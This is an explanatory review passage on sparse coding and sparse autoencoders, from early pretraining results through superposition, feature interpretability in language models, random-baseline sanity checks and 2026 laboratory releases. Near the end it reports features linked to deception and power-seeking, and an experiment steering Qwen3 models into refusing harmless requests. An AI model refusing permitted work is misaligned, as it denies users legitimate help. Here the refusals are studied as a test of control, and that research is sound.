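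Coates and Ng (2011) separated the choice of dictionary from the choice of encoder in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*. In cross-validation on CIFAR-10, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary scored 74.8% with its own sigmoid encoder and 76.7% with the simple thresholding step that Denil later analysed. An untrained dictionary of randomly chosen image patches scored 78.1% with the same kind of thresholding encoder.

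A dictionary of random noise did worse, at 73.2%, so the dictionary did have to resemble the data. Coates and Ng concluded that the directions only needed to roughly cover the space of inputs, though they expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries. The encoder made a large difference on Caltech 101, a set of photographs with only 30 labelled training images per class. A dictionary of random examples scored 72.6% with a full sparse coding search and 64.3% with the threshold. A dictionary learned by sparse coding also scored 72.6% with the search, so even here training the dictionary did not improve the score.

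Both studies used a single layer of features. They showed that a sparse autoencoder was a poor choice for that layer on these tasks, but they did not show whether deep networks needed pretraining.

### Training deep networks from random weights

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) tested this in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They trained networks with and without layer-wise pretraining, using the ReLU (rectifier), the S-shaped tanh or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, as the activation function. For pretraining they used denoising autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a clean input from a corrupted copy, and added an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. The table gives test errors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, distorted handwritten characters (NISTP) and photographs of toys on cluttered backgrounds (NORB). The networks had two hidden layers for NORB and three for the other datasets.

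| Activation | Pretraining | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | Yes | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |
| Rectifier | No | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Tanh | Yes | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Tanh | No | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Softplus | Yes | 1.17% | 49.52% | 33.27% | 19.19% |
| Softplus | No | 1.77% | 53.20% | 35.48% | 17.68% |

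Pretraining lowered the error of the tanh networks on all four datasets. For rectifiers, Glorot and colleagues found almost no improvement, and concluded that these networks could reach their best performance without pretraining when they had large labelled datasets. The evidence for this is clearest on NISTP and NORB, where the rectifier without pretraining had the lowest error of all. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, pretraining still lowered the rectifier's error slightly, by about half as much as for tanh.

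Active rectifiers do not shrink the gradient as sigmoids do. Rectifiers also made hidden layers sparse without an autoencoder. Between 68% and 83% of hidden activations were exactly zero, depending on the dataset, partly because of an L1 penalty during supervised training.

Pretraining remained useful when labels were scarce. On NORB, it greatly helped rectifier networks with few labelled images, but the advantage disappeared as the labelled set grew. Glorot and colleagues also predicted star ratings from restaurant reviews, using 10,000 labelled and 300,000 unlabelled reviews. The root mean squared error was 0.746 stars with pretraining and at least 0.833 without it.

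In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and did considerably better than any earlier system. Their network used rectified units and had 60 million parameters, compared with a billion in Le and colleagues' network. They left out unsupervised pretraining to simplify their experiments, although they expected it to help.

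### Late results with k-sparse autoencoders

The k-sparse autoencoder appeared in 2013, when pretraining was already in decline. In their first test, Makhzani and Frey kept the trained encoder fixed and trained a simple classifier on its codes. With 1,000 units and k = 25, the error on MNIST was 1.35%, compared with 1.60% for the next best method, a denoising autoencoder with dropout. Dropout switches off a random set of units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

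This lead depended on k. The error was 1.54% with k = 40 but 2.10% with k = 10, which was higher than for any other learned features in the comparison. Makhzani and Frey found that the features at k = 10 were too global and no longer divided a digit into parts.

After fine-tuning, the k-sparse autoencoder no longer did best. On MNIST, a network with two pretrained k-sparse layers had an error of 0.97%, compared with 0.85% for one with dropout autoencoders. On a simpler version of NORB, k-sparse features were again the best fixed features, with an error of 8.6% compared with 9.5% for the denoising autoencoder. After fine-tuning, the deep k-sparse network had an error of 7.4% and the deep dropout network 7.0%.

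Without pretraining, the errors were 1.60% on MNIST and 12.7% on NORB, so pretraining seems to have helped a great deal. But each pretrained network also kept its own regularisation, such as dropout, during fine-tuning. Makhzani and Frey did not report a dropout network that started from random weights, so it is unclear from their results how much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from dropout.

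### Why researchers stopped

Goodfellow and colleagues gave several reasons why unsupervised pretraining in general declined. Supervised networks with dropout or batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, outperformed it on medium-sized datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 labelled examples per class. Bayesian methods outperformed it on very small datasets. Pretraining was also hard to tune, because researchers had to choose settings for the first phase long before they could see their effect on the second. In a 2015 study of predicting chemical activity, pretraining made results slightly worse on average, although it helped significantly on many of the tasks.

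Goodfellow and colleagues did not single out sparse autoencoders. K-means and random patches were simpler and scored higher, so it is reasonable to infer that they made sparse autoencoders less attractive, but the Stanford studies did not measure what other researchers did next. The influence of the 2012 ImageNet network is also an inference. Its success showed that pretraining was unnecessary for a leading result, although Krizhevsky and colleagues did not set out to argue against pretraining.

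Researchers abandoned training each layer in turn to reconstruct its input, whether from a sparse code or another kind. The wider idea of learning from unlabelled data survived, at first in language processing. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this exception to how models represented words. Each word usually started as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it was, so every pair of different words was equally far apart. Pretrained models could learn which words were similar from billions of words of unlabelled text, and researchers could then reuse what the models had learned for tasks with few labels.

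Later language models such as GPT-2 also learn from large amounts of unlabelled text, but they predict the next token instead of reconstructing the input. All their layers train together, and the training objective doesn't require their hidden activations to be sparse.

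## Why did they return for language models in 2023, and how good are the features?

To understand how a language model works, researchers need parts that are small enough to study. Many single neurons are poor candidates because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic led researchers back to sparse autoencoders.

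### Superposition

According to this hypothesis, called superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, demonstrates this in a very small network:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is the strength of one feature. The matrix W compresses n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and training brings y as close to x as possible. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains, the network can represent up to m features in directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more, some directions must overlap.

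For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose b is zero. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the values before the ReLU are (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the output is exactly (1, 0, 0). When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so each has half its correct strength. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, so that few are active together. Superposition also makes both hidden neurons polysemantic, since one has a non-zero value for all three features and the other for two of them.

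Elhage and colleagues thought the polysemantic neurons in real networks were consistent with their toy model, but they were much less certain that the model's geometry and learning dynamics would also appear in them.

If superposition is right, each activation vector in a language model is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Sparse coding makes the same assumption about images, so an overcomplete sparse dictionary is a natural way to look for these directions. The input x is now a vector of activations from a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. Researchers in the 2000s judged a code mainly by how well a classifier could use it, but in 2023 they wanted each unit to have a meaning a person could state.

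Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid superposition by training language models with very sparse activations, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example in which a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, only one of which occurs at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

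They also considered running a full sparse coding search on an ordinary model's activations. They preferred an autoencoder because it could handle billions of examples, and because a powerful search might find features that the language model itself could not access. A simple encoder has about the same computing power as one of the model's own layers, so its limited accuracy, known as the amortisation gap, was partly an advantage.

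### The first language model dictionaries

Researchers had applied sparse methods to language before 2023. SPINE, a method from 2018, used a sparse autoencoder to make word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) easier to interpret, and Trifonov and colleagues worked on sparse sentence embeddings the same year. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to all the layers of a language model together. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge showed in a 2022 online post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, that an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover the features that had generated an artificial dataset.

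Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on that post in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They mainly studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. This vector has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. The autoencoders had ReLU units and used the same weights in the encoder and decoder. Their loss was squared error plus an L1 penalty. In the main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many directions as the input had dimensions.

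"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" scored features automatically. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In layer 1, a feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

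On average, the features scored higher than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and principal components. In the earlier layers, they also beat independent component analysis, which looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible. The two methods were about equal in layer 4, and in the final layer the autoencoder had little advantage over any method. Dictionaries with fewer directions than input dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones, so the scores alone are not evidence of superposition.

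Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They gave Pythia-410M sentences in which one person hands something to another, and copied in feature activations from a version with a different recipient. Shifting the model's predictions towards the new name took fewer edits with these features than with principal components. However, the dictionaries missed a lot of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstructions raised perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40.

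Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained their autoencoders on the activations of the 512 neurons in the MLP (the fully connected part) of a one-layer transformer. They used 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 directions in detail. The loss was again squared error plus an L1 penalty.

One member of the team scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, Claude used a description of each feature or neuron to predict which tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of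 the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. Among its strongest activations, the share was 98%. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.91. Replacing the MLP activations with reconstructions from the 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to predicting text. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

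### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the residual stream at the middle layer, using an L1 penalty that accounts for the directions' lengths. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the units were dead, leaving about 12 million in use.

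Many features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Others responded to one concept in several languages, or both to code with security flaws and to discussions of such flaws. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features and judged the strongest activations highly consistent with the proposed meanings. Templeton and colleagues had chosen these four features because they were easy to describe, so the four are not representative. Some features related to deception and power-seeking, but the team warned that the presence of such features does not show that the model lies.

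### Do the features beat random ones?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so these studies could not check their dictionaries against a correct answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, the last of which nests dictionaries inside one another, and gave each 3,200 units and a matching sparsity target.

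When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in real models, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. But TopK's success on the equally common features shows that this failure also depends on the design.

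Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 units each on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder weights fixed at random values. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. The table shows explained variance for JumpReLU and a causal editing score for BatchTopK. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same.

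| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also nearly matched full training on automated interpretability, at 0.88 against 0.90. However, it is a weak example of a random baseline, because training could still change its directions a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

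The probing results are harder to dismiss. Probing picks the single unit that best indicates a known concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that unit classifies new examples. With 225 active units, BatchTopK scored 0.70 whether it was fully trained or had random directions, and 0.65 with a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests and do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail.

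In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the language model instead. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features and then used the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated each one. Features from the trained version scored higher in the smaller models, but in the largest model the scores for the two versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

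Features from the random models were simpler, though. They mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found many single-word features when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer, but could not make much sense of the rest. A single-word feature is easy to describe, so it can score well even if the model has learned nothing. Interpretability scores are therefore poor evidence of learned computation unless researchers also measure how complex the features are.

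### Are they more useful than raw activations?

For a known concept, a simpler alternative to an autoencoder is a probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's raw activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 that seem to disagree about which is better. Gallifant and colleagues reported good results for autoencoder features on Gemma models, but compared them with the raw activations of only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, added a probe that combined raw activations from across the text, which reduced the autoencoder's apparent advantage. The studies also differed in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

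Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compared ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. One method takes the difference between average activations for different languages and adds it to the model's activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this method scored 84.5 with raw activations and 42.3 with autoencoder features, on a combined measure of correct language and relevance. The raw version used layer 20 and the autoencoder version used layer 25, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of layer. Even so, the result gives little reason to train an autoencoder for this task.

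Both comparisons concern concepts that researchers already knew and could label. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts instead. A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, whereas an autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without needing labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a probe or a raw direction when the target is known, and considering an autoencoder when a reusable set of features would help answer many questions. This is a good reply to the results on known tasks, but not to the random baselines, because researchers exploring a dictionary still need a way to tell which readable features the model learned.

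### Does the model use the features?

Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish three properties that researchers often treat as one. A feature is readable if its description predicts when it will be active, useful if it helps with a task, and mechanistically faithful if it reflects a computation the model itself performs.

Changing a feature can change the output even when the model does not normally use that feature, as an example from Makelov and colleagues (2024) shows. Suppose activations have two components. The first is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is normally zero. A researcher takes the direction halfway between them and copies the value along it from a Paris sentence into a Rome sentence. This changes the Rome activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the answer can change, although the model did not use the second component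 before the edit. Conversely, removing a feature that the model does use may have no effect if the model computes the same thing elsewhere.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that features can predict a model's errors without giving reliable control over them. They used eight datasets to look for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They removed likely artefacts, meaning features that seemed to track the answer letter, the prompt's format or the topic. Changing the remaining features shifted the models' preferences more than changing random active features did, but rarely corrected an answer. The direction of the effect also varied when they reordered the options or reworded the prompt. When they tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, another error detector, 95.5% of the features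 it relied on failed their check for such artefacts.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested 27 autoencoders from eight language models on 1,000 prompts. In every autoencoder, adding irrelevant context or a new format around a request changed the features more than small edits to its wording or punctuation did. A description of a feature based on one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for another, even when the request is the same.

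### Laboratory use in 2026

AI companies have trained large sets of autoencoders for other researchers to use. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024, and later Gemma Scope 2, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues used in 2026. He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained JumpReLU autoencoders on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). For the two smaller models, the autoencoders cover the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer. On Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions of the attention outputs generally preserved the model's predictions less well than reconstructions of the residual stream or MLP outputs.

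He and colleagues also used features to make the models refuse requests. They looked for features that were active often and strongly in an example where an assistant declines to explain how to hack a computer. Strengthening selected features steered the models towards refusing. The aim was to make the models refuse harmless requests too, so the test measured control over behaviour, not the ability to recognise harm. Any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted as a refusal. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that constantly amplifying refusal features can impair a model's unrelated abilities.
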